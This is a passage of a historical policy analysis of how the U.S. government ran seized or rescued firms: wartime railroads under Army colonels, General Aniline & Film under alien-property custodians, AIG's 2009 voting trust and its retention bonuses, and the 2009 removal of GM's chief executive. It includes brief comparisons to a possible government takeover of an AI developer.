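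Truman used the same arrangement for much longer during the Korean War. This time two of the unions had asked for a seizure, in a telegram of August 4, 1950. His August 25 order covered nearly 200 railroads and let their managers and boards of directors keep running them in the companies' names (Truman Library, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, 1950). Karl Bendetsen, the Assistant Secretary of the Army responsible for operations, had never run a railroad. He put the Army's Chief of Transportation in charge and divided the country into seven regions.

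All seven regional directors were railroad executives whom the Army had recalled to active duty as Reserve officers, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Dispute Between the Railway Carriers and Four Operating Brotherhoods* (1951). The committee listed the presidents of these six companies among them:

- Southern
- Norfolk & Western
- Baltimore & Ohio
- New York Central
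- Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific
- Northern Pacific

John D. Farrington was president of the Rock Island, a railroad Truman had already seized in July. A photograph in Utah Digital Newspapers shows him as a colonel under the words "Same job, different clothes". According to the caption, he had to put on the uniform to keep control of his own line, and he now directed 20 other lines as well.

*When an Army at war must help at home* (Kirkpatrick, 2007) recounts that the Army ran the seized railroads with 46 officers, one sergeant and eight civilian clerks. They stayed in the background as much as they could. When snow trapped a passenger train in the Sierra Nevada in January 1952, the Army could send its own troops and tracked vehicles to help rescue the 226 people aboard, while a civilian agency would have had to ask for them.

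Kirkpatrick calls interruptions rare and describes a wave of "sick strikes" in December 1950. However, the Senate committee reports that early in 1951 yard workers at nearly all the important terminals called in sick, crippling the entire railroad system. The Army had already gone to court, and a trainmen's union paid $100,000 in fines for contempt. On February 8 the Army ordered workers to return within 48 hours or face dismissal and loss of seniority. It also raised pay by 12 cents an hour for yard workers and 5 cents for road crews. Almost all the yard workers returned.

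### What the commission changed

As an officer on active duty, a railroad president was under military law and had to obey the Chief of Transportation. He could also give orders to competing railroads, which his company had no authority to let him do. The Army's colonels kept their company posts, whereas McAdoo had made his regional directors, who held similar power in 1918, give up theirs.

They also had much the same financial interests as before. Bendetsen told the Senate committee that he hoped to settle with each railroad by an exchange of releases, in which the company would drop any claim for the taking and the government would give up any claim to the profits. A colonel who kept costs down was therefore still helping his company's shareholders.

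The committee found that the railroads ran smoothly and that the public noticed no difference from private management, but that the Army's organization represented the views of railroad management almost exclusively. To the unions, the February order looked like management using the government's power to set wages in the middle of a dispute. Its raises were only about half of what the railroads had accepted in a tentative agreement in December, which the unions had rejected because its other terms were poor. So the order did not require the colonels to act against their companies, and it does not show whether they would have.

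The committee's majority approved of commissioning railroad executives but thought the Army should have put experienced union people in equally responsible posts. The majority was plainly sympathetic to the unions, and a minority objected to investigating a dispute that was still going on. The majority's complaint is convincing nonetheless, because a commissioned railroad president answered to the Army while still answering to his company, and his employees saw the same man with more power.

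In 1946, the government put a naval officer, Vice Admiral Moreell, in charge of the civilian agency that oversaw the seized coal mines, but his rank gave him no power to court-martial mine managers.

### Uniforms and cooperation

When owners cooperated, the choice of agency made little difference to daily operations. The Interior Department, the Commerce Department and the Army all relied on existing managers who knew the business and wanted it to continue.

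The owners' cooperation could not end a strike by itself. Miners stayed out after the Interior Department seized the mines in May 1946. That same month, railroad workers struck six days after Truman put the lines under the Office of Defense Transportation, and they went back only as he was asking Congress for power to draft strikers. Soldiers did better at ending strikes at Inglewood and in Philadelphia, but the Army's control of the railroads did not prevent the walkouts of 1950 and 1951.

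Running a seized company is harder when its owner refuses to cooperate, and Montgomery Ward is the only company here that both a military and a civilian agency tried to run against its chairman's wishes. The Army clearly did better than the Commerce Department, but it had ten months instead of two weeks. A civilian agency with the same staff, time and determination might have done as well. At S. A. Woods, the Army had preferred to bring in a private company.

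*The Army and Industrial Manpower* calls seizure "an unqualified success" as a way to maintain production, but effective as a way to enforce labor policy only while the seizure lasted. The judgment on production is too generous, given the coal strikes and Air Associates' later delays, but the one on labor policy accurately describes what happened at Ward's.

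## General Aniline and Film, 1942–1965: directors appointed by the holder of seized shares

In February 1942 the government took about 97 percent of the shares of General Aniline & Film, which made dyes, camera film and copying machines. The government could therefore elect the whole board, which the Army could not do at Montgomery Ward. It kept that power until March 1965, through five presidencies, and could replace a director or the company's president without a new executive order. TIME counted 434 enemy companies that the government seized during the war, and General Aniline was by far the largest and the one it held longest.

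General Aniline had been one of the main foreign businesses of IG Farben, the German chemical trust. On paper its owner was a Swiss company, IG Chemie, later renamed Interhandel. *The Crime and Punishment of I.G. Farben* (Borkin, 1979) describes how Farben hid its control behind Swiss and Dutch firms. Borkin had worked on the Justice Department's cases against Farben, so he was not neutral, but he quotes Farben's own papers. In June 1940 the Swiss company cut its legal ties to Farben, hoping to protect General Aniline from seizure. A Farben official had privately assured the German economics ministry that the ties would continue in other forms. The central question in a fifteen-year lawsuit was whether those ties did continue.

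### Dismissals before the seizure

A majority of General Aniline's directors tried to prevent a seizure by changing the company's leadership. In the fall of 1941 they dismissed the president, D. A. Schmitz, whose brother Hermann was one of Farben's leaders. They replaced him with John Mack, a lawyer and neighbor of Roosevelt's who had nominated Roosevelt for president in 1932, and added William Bullitt, a former ambassador to France, to the board. According to TIME's *ALIEN PROPERTY*, a former attorney general, Homer Cummings, suggested the new names for a fee of $100,000. Mack received $90,000 a year and continued to practice law.

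General Aniline had needed a Treasury license to do business since June 1941 under Roosevelt's freeze on foreign-owned assets, which gave officials power over the company before the government owned any shares. Fifty Treasury agents spent a month inside the company, and in January 1942 the Treasury dismissed five senior executives without warning, froze their money and barred them from the premises. All five were naturalized Americans born in Germany, and four had once worked for Farben.

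The Treasury worried about what General Aniline's employees could see, though TIME's *Strange Doings at Aniline* mentions no sabotage. Three German citizens at the film plant had developed footage of secret tank tests, and staff of the copying-machine division regularly visited defense plants to install and repair equipment. The company protested that the dismissals would hamper vital work, including the production of 90 percent of the khaki dye for American uniforms. Treasury officials replied that its war production was fairly standardized and that second-rank managers could keep it going. According to TIME, the officials would rather have wrecked the company than taken further chances.

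By April the Treasury had dismissed about 50 people, and morale among the rest was getting worse. The new directors later wrote that government agencies had removed many of the main executives, engineers, chemists and key operators. The directors had no time to train successors and had to hire from outside in wartime, when good people were scarce. The Treasury seems to have relied heavily on German birth and past employment, which are poor evidence of any one person's loyalty.

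### Instructions to the new board

Secretary of the Treasury Henry Morgenthau took title to the shares on February 16, 1942. On March 11 Roosevelt created the Office of Alien Property Custodian, headed by Leo Crowley, and three days later a new board took over General Aniline. Borkin credits Crowley with replacing the directors, but TIME says the Treasury picked the first four, and Crowley did not formally take over the shares until April 24.

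The new president and chairman was Robert McConnell, an engineer and financier who had managed an investment trust. The other three directors were Robert Wilson of Pan American Petroleum, George Moffett of Corn Products Refining and Albert Marshall of Rumford Chemical Works. TIME described them as better able to manage a chemical business than the "political protectorate" before them.

The International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case*, a volume of documents from Switzerland's later suit, reprints parts of the company's wartime reports to shareholders. They show that the government put few instructions in writing. On April 7 Morgenthau, with Crowley's approval, wrote to McConnell that the directors should restaff the company with competent Americans, use its plants fully for the war and follow sound business methods. Crowley added that the company must never return to German ownership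 or influence. Within those limits, the board decided what to make, whom to hire and where to invest.

Crowley nominated the directors and elected them with the government's shares. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, he could also give the company orders directly. The Office of Alien Property Custodian's *Annual report for the period March 11, 1942, to June 30, 1943* explains that by the end of 1942 its vesting orders for businesses routinely included the power to "direct, manage, and control" them.

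Crowley's office preferred to use that power sparingly. It kept a vested company's existing managers if it trusted them, and let them run the details of the business as long as production was satisfactory. It put some of its own salaried employees on boards, and stationed representatives at a few plants vital to the war, where they reported daily. Replacing managers was difficult because people were reluctant to leave secure jobs for a seized company unless the office could promise adequate pay and job security.

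### Output and research

TIME reported in April 1942 that the dismissals had not yet affected output or profits, largely because of government orders. The new directors wrote in their first annual report that four of the company's five plants had set production records in the previous three months. Output of dyes for military uniforms and equipment rose by more than 60 percent in 1943, and film production by about 18 percent. The camera factory switched almost entirely to war goods and more than quadrupled its output of them.

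The directors reported these figures themselves, and wartime demand would have raised output under almost any management. Even so, the figures show that the government could remove much of a technical company's leadership without losing production. The Treasury was right that second-rank managers could keep making products the company already knew how to make.

Before the war, nearly all of General Aniline's products had come from Farben's laboratories in Germany, and Germans had decided what it made and sold. The new board concluded that the company could not survive in its field after the war without research of its own. It set up a research division and roughly doubled the research staff in 1943. By early 1944 some new products were in use and others had reached pilot plants. The government's security policy therefore required it both to replace the people it had removed and to build up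 the knowledge that used to come from Germany. Because an AI developer's products change every few months, losing its researchers would harm it much sooner than it would a dye manufacturer.

The government was also a large customer of the company it controlled. General Aniline sold film and other photographic materials to government agencies well below normal prices. It owned more than 4,000 patents and patent applications, and the board agreed to license any of them for war needs when the proper agency asked. Both policies made sense in wartime. But the low prices cost the government, as the main shareholder, some of what it saved as a buyer, and the private holders of the remaining 3 percent of the shares lost money without any such savings.

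### The Justice Department as shareholder

In October 1946 the Justice Department's Office of Alien Property took over the custodian's functions, and from then on the attorney general voted the shares. Jack Frye, who had just left as president of the airline TWA, became General Aniline's president in 1947. He knew how to run a large company, but his career had been in aviation rather than chemicals.

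The attorney general could do far more with the shares than an Army officer could with a seized store. In 1954 he merged General Dyestuff, another company seized in 1942, into General Aniline by exchanging stock, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971). General Dyestuff had grown out of Farben's American sales companies.

By 1957 the company had assets of $163 million, and its sales the previous year were $133 million. TIME's *World Court Case* credited "U.S. stewardship" with building it into a vast chemical and camera business. That is too generous without a comparison to other chemical companies, because the whole American industry grew quickly after the war. But the figures show that government directors had not let the company decay.

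Uncertainty about who would own the company began early and lasted two decades. The law firm that advised the new board in 1942 regarded the job as strictly interim. In early 1944 the directors told shareholders they looked forward to the company's continued operation as an American-owned enterprise, but the government did not sell it for another 21 years. A company like this has trouble raising money by issuing new shares, because buyers cannot tell who will control it. Its executives also have to plan factories that will take years to pay off, knowing that a court ruling or a sale could bring in a new board.

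### Board seats as patronage

Critics complained that the government treated seats on General Aniline's board as political rewards. The temptation was obvious because the company paid its own executives, at rates well above government salaries, and the Senate did not have to confirm them. Each new attorney general also controlled enough votes to replace the directors. TIME called the company a "Government fief" in one of its articles on the eventual settlement.

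However, the best-known political appointments came before the seizure. Private directors chose Mack and Bullitt because they were close to Roosevelt, and the Treasury replaced them with people from industry. Crowley's office also promised to make its appointments public. This is good evidence against political favoritism in 1942, but it doesn't show how directors were chosen over the next two decades. Frye's appointment shows that later attorneys general did not insist on experience in chemicals, though someone without it can still be a capable executive rather than a political favorite.

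### Crowley's other job

Crowley's private employment raised a more specific objection. In January 1942, before he took office, United States News' *From the Archives* (1942) reported that he was chairman and president of a utility company, Standard Gas & Electric. His friends expected him to keep that job and his post as head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation while he served as custodian. Critics objected that he drew pay from the utility while choosing the leaders of seized companies, and that some of his appointees had ties to it.

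In Crowley's defense, his job at the utility was public knowledge when Roosevelt appointed him. The Treasury had picked General Aniline's first four directors, and by TIME's description none of them came from the utility. The criticism can therefore apply only to later appointments.

But disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. If people connected with the utility had influence over Crowley's pay, he had a reason to do them favors, whether or not the appointees were qualified. Conflict-of-interest law would make such an arrangement much harder today. Crowley also relied on old associates inside the government. His deputy, James Markham, had joined him at the deposit insurance agency in 1933 and later succeeded him as custodian. That appointment is easier to defend, because Markham was a government lawyer whose work Crowley had known for years.

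### Interhandel's claim

The government held General Aniline for so long mainly because it could not establish that it owned the shares. Before the seizure, a representative of the Swiss company had proposed as a compromise that its shares go into a voting trust with two equal trustees, one chosen by that company and one by the United States. The Treasury rejected this almost immediately because it believed Farben would choose the Swiss trustee. AIG's trustees in 2009 had no foreign claimant to share power with.

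After the First World War, the government had sold seized German companies to Americans, and some of the companies came back under German control. Officials also feared that this would happen again, so in 1946 the custodian ruled that only Americans could buy or later hold the seized shares of companies important to defense, including General Aniline.

Interhandel sued for its shares in October 1948. It did not dispute that Farben had controlled it before June 1940, but argued that it had been a genuine Swiss company since then. Swiss government investigators examined Interhandel's files and agreed. American officials, who by then had thousands of captured Farben documents, replied that the 1940 separation was another attempt to hide Farben's control. The captured papers that Borkin quotes make the American view more plausible, but no court decided the question.

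The American court dismissed Interhandel's suit because the company did not produce all the bank records the court had demanded. Swiss secrecy law prevented it from doing so. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court revived the suit, holding that dismissal was too harsh when a company had been unable to comply. Switzerland had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in October 1957. In March 1959 that court declined to hear the merits because Interhandel could once again pursue its claim in American courts.

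The Trading with the Enemy Act stopped the government from selling the shares while a suit for their return was pending, so the attorney general was choosing the company's directors while defending his right to own it. In October 1962 Congress allowed a sale before the suit ended if the proceeds stayed in escrow until the parties settled. Under a 1963 compromise, Interhandel and the United States would split equally the proceeds from the 89 percent of the seized shares that Interhandel claimed, and the United States would keep the proceeds from the other 11 percent.

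In March 1965 Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach opened the bids, and the shares sold for more than $329 million. The department's financial adviser told Time that the price was "beyond their wildest dreams". Under the formula, the United States' share was about $183 million and Interhandel's was about $146 million, before taxes and other deductions.

Borkin reports that fifteen years earlier, Interhandel had offered to drop its claim for $14 million. The Justice Department's alien property chief recommended accepting, but the attorney general would pay only $12 million, and the department's staff opposed any settlement because they wanted to win in court. Over the next fifteen years, the company's growth under government directors made Interhandel's claim far more valuable. In 1971, people with an old claim arising from General Dyestuff were still asking the U.S. Court of Claims for $22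 million of the sale proceeds.

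## AIG after 2008: an installed chief executive and a three-person trust

At General Aniline, the attorney general voted the government's shares himself. When the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG) in September 2008, it had three private citizens vote its shares under a written trust agreement. But AIG did not issue those shares until March 2009, after almost six months under a chief executive picked by the Treasury, with Federal Reserve staff working in its offices. Most of the government's early control came from its loan to the company.

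### The loan and Edward Liddy

AIG's worst trouble came from its subsidiary AIG Financial Products. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a security such as a mortgage bond defaults. As mortgage securities lost value in 2008, the buyers demanded tens of billions of dollars in cash collateral, which AIG could not raise. AIG would have been insolvent by the end of September 16 without outside money, according to *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to review the bailouts.

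That day the Federal Reserve Board authorized the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to lend AIG up to $85 billion. AIG disclosed that the loan had a two-year term and an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks. AIG also had to issue preferred stock that could convert into 77.9 percent of its common stock. In November the Treasury invested another $40 billion through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the main bailout fund, and received rights to a further 2 percent.

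Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wanted a new chief executive as part of the rescue. AIG's directors replaced Robert Willumstad, who had held the job for three months, with Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate. Liddy worked for $1 a year, though he kept shares in Goldman Sachs, a large buyer of AIG's swaps. The directors gave way because the company needed the government's money, as Air Associates' directors had in 1941.

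### The trust agreement

On January 16, 2009, the New York Fed set up a trust to hold the preferred stock. The *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) explains that the New York Fed did not want to vote the shares itself because this might conflict with its work on bank supervision and monetary policy. A central bank that controls a huge insurer might favor its own investment, or people might suspect that it did.

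According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the Treasury also had no legal authority to hold the stock in September 2008. It gained that authority in October, when Congress created TARP, and was buying other AIG shares in November. By January, the main reason for a trust was probably to keep both agencies out of board elections.

| Subject | What the agreement provided |
|---|---|
| Choice of trustees (1.02) | The New York Fed appointed them after consulting the Treasury |
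| Beneficiary (1.01) | The Treasury alone, with any proceeds going into the government's general fund |
| Eligibility (3.01) | No officers or employees of the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, and nobody with a material financial interest in AIG or the New York Fed |
| Decisions (2.03) | A majority of the three decided, and all the shares went the same way |
| Voting (2.04) | Full discretion, including the election and removal of directors, except for four changes to AIG's charter and stock terms that the trustees had to support |
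| Board candidates (2.04) | Nobody who had been an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the past year |
| Management (2.04) | Trustees could not join the board or run daily operations |
| Sale of the shares (2.05) | Only with the New York Fed's approval, after it consulted the Treasury |
| Removal (3.02) | The other two trustees could remove a colleague if they agreed; criminal charges involving dishonesty, or a New York Fed finding of untrustworthiness or neglect of duty, normally disqualified a trustee |
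| Pay (3.04) | $100,000 a year |

The first trustees were Jill Considine, a former chairman of the company that settles most American securities trades; Chester Feldberg, a former chairman of Barclays Americas; and Douglas Foshee, who ran the energy company El Paso. When Foshee resigned in February 2010, the New York Fed replaced him with the fund manager Peter Langerman (New York Fed, *Statement Regarding Appointment of New Trustee to AIG Credit Facility Trust*, 2010). Feldberg told Congress that he had begun his career at the New York Fed (Feldberg, 2009, in *Hearing on the Collapse and Federal Rescue of AIG*). The ban on trustees' financial interests in the bank exempted Federal Reserve pensions.

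The trustees had to act in the Treasury's interests, which in practice meant getting as much money as possible for the shares. The New York Fed added a nonbinding view that repaying the government and avoiding disruption to financial markets were both consistent with this goal. The agreement gave the trustees no separate duty to AIG's policyholders.

The case study in the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections* records a public debate over how independent the trustees were. The trust agreement protected their independence in board elections fairly well, because the New York Fed could not dismiss a trustee simply for choosing directors it disliked. But the bank kept considerable power over other matters. It received the minutes of the trustees' meetings, controlled the defense of any lawsuit against the trust and filled vacancies among the trustees. If the trustees found the agreement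 unclear, they could decline to act until the bank sent written instructions, which they then had to follow. The Federal Reserve Board could also end the arrangement by withdrawing its authorization.

### New York Fed staff inside AIG

The New York Fed had no legal authority to regulate AIG, so it relied on its rights as a lender. *Extent of Federal Agencies' Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009), a report by the inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP), describes these rights. One condition of the loan was that the New York Fed be "reasonably satisfied in all respects" with AIG's corporate governance. AIG also needed the New York Fed's approval for certain major decisions that might reduce its ability to repay.

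Within about two weeks of signing the loan, the New York Fed had a team on site, which the Congressional Oversight Panel puts at roughly 25 people. More than 100 Bank of New York Mellon employees supported the team, along with investment bankers from Morgan Stanley and outside lawyers. The team tracked AIG's cash and its progress in selling businesses, and attended board meetings as observers. According to the Federal Reserve, the team both monitored AIG's strategy and pay policies and worked with management to develop them.

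Pay was one of the team's early targets. In October 2008, when there were no trustees yet, the team learned that AIG was about to spend more than $1 billion on bonuses, retention awards and deferred pay. It objected in writing, and AIG cut its 2008 bonus pool by 30 percent and made part of the senior executives' bonuses depend on progress in repaying the government.

The trustees had more influence over who sat on the board. By mid-2010 they had elected 11 of the 13 directors. The Treasury named the other two in April 2010, using a right it gained when AIG missed four quarterly dividends on preferred stock the Treasury held. The trustees, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury also helped AIG recruit a new chief executive, chief risk officer, general counsel and chief administrative officer.

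The government changed AIG's leadership more than its strategy. New York Fed officials told the panel that the restructuring followed a plan AIG already had in September 2008 to sell many businesses, shut down most of Financial Products and keep the core insurance companies. The officials had an interest in playing down their role, but an internal Fed email from September 13 does describe AIG's plan to sell about $40 billion of assets.

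Treasury did much less. Neil Barofsky, the TARP inspector general, said in Central Banking's *Barofsky* that there had been "virtually none" of the oversight he would have expected from Treasury. He thought the New York Fed did supervise AIG, but with different concerns from Treasury's. Congress's audit office, GAO, regularly published indicators of AIG's finances and of how much the government stood to lose, but had no part in running the company.

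### The March 2009 retention payments

In December 2007, nine months before the rescue, AIG Financial Products had created a retention plan for its staff. Much of their pay was in deferred compensation tied to the unit's results, and the losses on its swaps were wiping it out. By March 2009 they had lost around $790 million in this way. The plan promised about $475 million over two years to people who stayed:

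- nearly $69 million in December 2008;
- about $168 million in March 2009, to around 400 people;
- the rest in March 2010, which had shrunk to $198 million by the following August, probably because people who left lost their second award.

The March 2009 awards averaged just over $400,000, or 2.5 times base salary. The largest, to an executive vice president, was more than $4 million.

AIG's managers argued that they needed these people to close out the unit's contracts without large new losses. The contracts were complicated, and the traders who had written them understood them best. In June 2009, the unit still had contracts with a face value of about $1.3 trillion. New York Fed officials accepted the managers' argument, although they saw the traders' deals as a source of AIG's problems.

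The argument did not apply to everyone in the plan. A kitchen assistant received $7,700, a mailroom assistant $7,000 and a file administrator $700. These sums were trivial next to the traders' awards, but they show that AIG had promised money to the whole unit without working out who would be hard to replace.

Government officials were slow to tell one another about the plan. A New York Fed vice president heard the totals on October 1, 2008, and the leaders of the on-site team recalled learning them on November 11. The New York Fed did not send the Treasury the amounts and dates until February 28, 2009, two weeks before the main payment. Its email warned that the awards would be hard for either agency to defend. A Treasury official later told the inspector general that the message had raised no concerns. Timothy Geithner, who had run the New York Fed until he became Treasury Secretary that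 January, apparently learned the details on March 10. He called Liddy to object, but AIG paid the money three days later.

AIG's lawyers had concluded that the contracts were binding. Outside counsel for the Treasury and the New York Fed reached the same preliminary view, and the Justice Department later saw little chance of overturning the awards. The Treasury had imposed pay limits on 57 AIG executives in November, but none of them was among the 400. The trustees had held their shares for only nine days, and a shareholder's vote does not cancel an employment contract. The government had also kept AIG out of bankruptcy, where a court could have forced people with contracts to accept less than AIG owed them.

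The government had one strong bargaining position, in the fall of 2008, when it could have made further money conditional on changes to the plan. The inspector general and the Congressional Oversight Panel both fault officials for missing this chance. But the staff might have quit if the Treasury had tried. An AI developer's researchers would have similar bargaining power if they understood systems that nobody else could safely run or shut down.

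### Repayments and resignations

After the payments became public, some employees received threats, and members of Congress proposed heavy taxes on the money. AIG asked everyone who had received more than $100,000 to return half. By the end of August, employees had pledged to return about $45 million and had repaid a little over $19 million. In April, the Treasury had also required AIG to pay it $165 million over five years to make up for the payments. Because the public had a claim to nearly 80 percent of AIG's stock, most of that money came out of the government's investment, and none came from the employees.

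AIG and New York Fed managers told the inspector general that hundreds of people had resigned from Financial Products and other units because of uncertainty about pay. Dozens of directors and officers had left, and the departures were reportedly heaviest at Financial Products.

Yet the unit kept shrinking quickly. It had 44,000 trading positions in September 2008 and about 14,000 in the spring of 2010. The cash it might have to post if AIG's credit rating were downgraded fell from more than $20 billion to about $4 billion. Recovering markets helped, and so did the New York Fed, which had financed the purchase of many of the assets behind the worst swaps. This record fits the managers' claim that they needed experienced staff, because most of the staff were paid. It also suggests the unit could lose many people and still do the work.

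### Benmosche and the pay official

Liddy left in the summer of 2009. His successor, Robert Benmosche, had run the insurer MetLife and wanted a normal salary. The decision was up to Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer the Treasury had appointed in June to review pay at the companies with the largest bailouts. Feinberg set pay for AIG's 25 highest-paid people and reviewed pay plans for the next 75. He generally capped cash salaries at $500,000, wanted most compensation in stock that executives could not sell for years, and required them to return incentive pay if it had been based on false figures.

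He approved $10.5 million a year for Benmosche, including $7.5 million in long-term stock. His staff explained that Benmosche had played no part in AIG's collapse and that few experienced insurance executives would take such a job for much less. A retired executive may take over a company for $1 a year in an emergency, but the government could not count on finding another who would do so for a job that would take years.

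Feinberg also told AIG to reduce the $198 million in retention awards due in 2010 and insisted that the people whose pay he reviewed honor their repayment pledges. Once employees had returned the $45 million, he allowed AIG to give them some noncash pay. He froze the 2010 salaries of all but one of the Financial Products executives who received awards that year.

AIG's chairman complained in the 2009 annual report that some of these rulings made "little business sense" and cost the company good people. Five top executives, including the general counsel, invoked a right to severance in December 2009, though at least three of them changed their minds. Feinberg doubted that his decisions were driving people away and told Congress that most departures had come before he made any. The timing supports his view of the earlier resignations, but many people may have left because they expected limits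 like his. One AIG manager told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the company had lost some people but kept many more.

In a 2013 review described in ThinkAdvisor's *Exec bonuses under TARP take fire* (2013), the inspector general accused the Treasury of failing to rein in excessive pay and relying too much on what the companies proposed. Benmosche's package for 2012 was still $10.5 million, including $3 million in cash, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2013). ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. May Never Get Back its Investment in AIG* (2012) reported that he had also told the inspector general AIG would not keep the pay rules once it left TARP. Feinberg's rulings changed how AIG paid its top executives during the bailout, but the company treated them as temporary.

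### Selling the shares

AIG lost about $99 billion in 2008. It made small profits in the middle of 2009, lost $8.9 billion at the end of the year and made $1.5 billion in early 2010. Its share of the American property insurance market held fairly steady through 2009, while its share of life insurance fell. Life insurance customers could cancel at any time, and many did when AIG was in the news.

In June 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion, while Benmosche promised them a profit. On January 14, 2011, the trustees converted their preferred stock into common stock, transferred it to the Treasury and dissolved the trust. The Treasury sold its common shares in six public offerings, the last in December 2012, and made money overall, as Benmosche had promised. Rising markets contributed to the profit, as did the decision not to sell AIG's assets in a hurry.

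By the time the government was withdrawing from AIG, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen the whole group and admitted failing at it, no longer existed. SIGTARP's *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012) explained that the Federal Reserve would become AIG's main regulator only if the company fell into one of two legal categories. For a time, then, officials had more control over AIG as shareholders and lenders than as regulators, and they were giving up that control.

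### Starr International v. United States

Maurice Greenberg ran AIG for more than 35 years before he left in 2005. His company, Starr International, had once owned 12 percent of AIG, and in 2011 it sued the government for more than $40 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders. Mintz's *Federal Circuit Rules that Starr International Lacks Standing to Pursue Class Claims* (2017) describes the two steps that Starr challenged. First, the government demanded nearly 80 percent of AIG in exchange for a loan. Then, in June 2009, AIG carried out a reverse stock split that turned every 20 common shares into one, which freed up enough authorized shares for the government's stock to convert. Starr argued that the split cheated shareholders of a separate vote on issuing more stock.

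In 2015 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled that taking the shares had been an "illegal exaction", meaning that the government had demanded property without the authority to do so. The Federal Reserve Act let the New York Fed lend to AIG and charge interest, but not take over the company as a condition of a loan. The judge still awarded Starr nothing, reasoning that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shareholders would probably have lost everything. He also rejected the claim about the stock split.

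The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit threw out the first part of that ruling in May 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), any claim over the taking of the shares belonged to AIG, so shareholders could not bring it themselves. The court upheld the decision on the stock split. AIG could have sued, but it had refused to join the case, according to the ABA Journal's *Former AIG chief can't contest bailout terms, appeals court rules*. Its directors made that choice in January 2013. The government had sold its last common shares a month earlier, but most of the directors owed their seats to the trustees or the Treasury.

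In March 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal. The appeals court had not decided whether the Federal Reserve may demand control of a company in return for an emergency loan. Its ruling makes that question hard to raise again, because the company's own board would have to sue.

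## General Motors in 2009: replacing the chief executive and board, then stepping back

In March 2009 the Treasury forced out General Motors' chief executive. It had no legal power to dismiss him, but GM needed another government loan to stay in business. That summer a bankruptcy sale made the Treasury GM's majority owner, and it chose most of a new board and promised to let managers run the company. Unlike the New York Fed, which had given the AIG shares to trustees, the Treasury held its GM shares itself, so its promise was the main thing keeping officials out of GM's business.

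### The Auto Team

By December 2008 GM could no longer borrow privately. After a rescue bill failed in the Senate, the Bush administration lent the company $13.4 billion from TARP. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009), the terms required GM to give up its private passenger aircraft, get approval for bonuses to certain executives, and submit a plan showing that it could survive and repay the loan.

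On February 15, 2009, President Obama announced a task force to review the plans of GM and Chrysler. Treasury Secretary Geithner and Lawrence Summers, the director of the National Economic Council, chaired it. A smaller Treasury group, the Auto Team, did most of the work. Steven Rattner, a co-founder of a private equity firm, and Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had worked for the United Steelworkers, led its staff of 15. Rattner and Bloom reported to Geithner and Summers, who reported to Obama.

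Nobody on the team had experience in the car industry, according to SIGTARP's *Factors Affecting the Decisions of General Motors and Chrysler* (2010). When a writer for WardsAuto asked Rattner why, he brought up the three car company chiefs who had flown to Washington on private jets to ask for a bailout. The criticism was fair, but it hardly explains why the team needed no one who had run a factory or a dealer network. The team relied on Boston Consulting Group, the financial adviser Rothschild, and off-the-record talks with analysts for industry knowledge.

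### How Rattner removed Rick Wagoner

GM submitted its plan on February 17, and the Auto Team judged it too optimistic. GM's market share had been falling by 0.7 percent a year for three decades, but the plan assumed it would fall by only 0.3 percent a year. GM also had too many weak dealers, lost money in Europe and depended on large vehicles for its profits. It would have had to sell almost a million more cars a year in 2013 and 2014 to cover its growing obligations to retirees.

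Rattner criticized GM's managers in an article for Fortune (Rattner, 2009). The Treasury had to approve unusual transactions of more than $100 million, and GM's requests came with so little analysis that he thought it had perhaps the weakest finance operation his team had seen in a major company. GM had used up $21 billion in cash in a year and another $13 billion in the first quarter of 2009. Its chairman and chief executive, Rick Wagoner, seemed to blame nearly everything on the financial crisis, oil prices, the yen and the union.

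Rattner was defending his own decision, and he admits he had met Wagoner only a few times. The cash figures and the poor paperwork are better evidence than his impressions of the company's culture, such as his complaint about executives working behind locked glass doors.

In mid-March Wagoner told Rattner that he hoped to stay a few more years but would leave if that would help save GM, though he said neither he nor his board thought it would. The next day Rattner met Wagoner's deputy, Fritz Henderson, who had also spent his career at GM. Rattner would have considered an outsider but doubted he could recruit a first-rate one during the crisis. He recommended making Henderson interim chief executive, replacing at least half the board and appointing an outside director as chairman.

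Steven Rattner, who led Obama's auto task force, asked GM chief executive Rick Wagoner to step aside on March 27, and Wagoner agreed, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2009). On March 30, Obama announced that Wagoner was leaving and gave GM 60 days to produce a tougher plan. GM received another $6.36 billion in loans during that time.

GM's directors had the formal power to keep Wagoner. But according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Steven Rattner*, Rattner later said that GM and Chrysler would have run out of money by the end of March. To keep Wagoner, the board would therefore have had to find another lender within days. An AI developer that private investors were still willing to fund could turn down a request like Rattner's to replace its chief executive.

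### The bankruptcy sale and the new board

GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1. A new company bought the parts of the business worth keeping in a sale that closed on July 10, and most of the debts stayed with the old company. The old shareholders lost their entire stake. The Treasury put in another $30.1 billion, bringing its total investment to $49.5 billion, and exchanged most of its loans for shares in the new company.

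| Owner of the new GM | Share of common stock | Say in the first board |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury | 60.8% | Ten directors |
| UAW retiree health trust | 17.5% | One director, but no right to vote its shares |
| Canada and Ontario | About 12% | One director |
| Old GM's bondholders and other unsecured creditors | 10% | None |

Henderson held the thirteenth seat. The Treasury's ten directors included some members of the old board. Edward Whitacre, a former chairman of AT&T, became chairman. The others included Daniel Akerson of the private equity firm Carlyle Group and retired heads of Coca-Cola and a railroad. None of the ten had run a carmaker.

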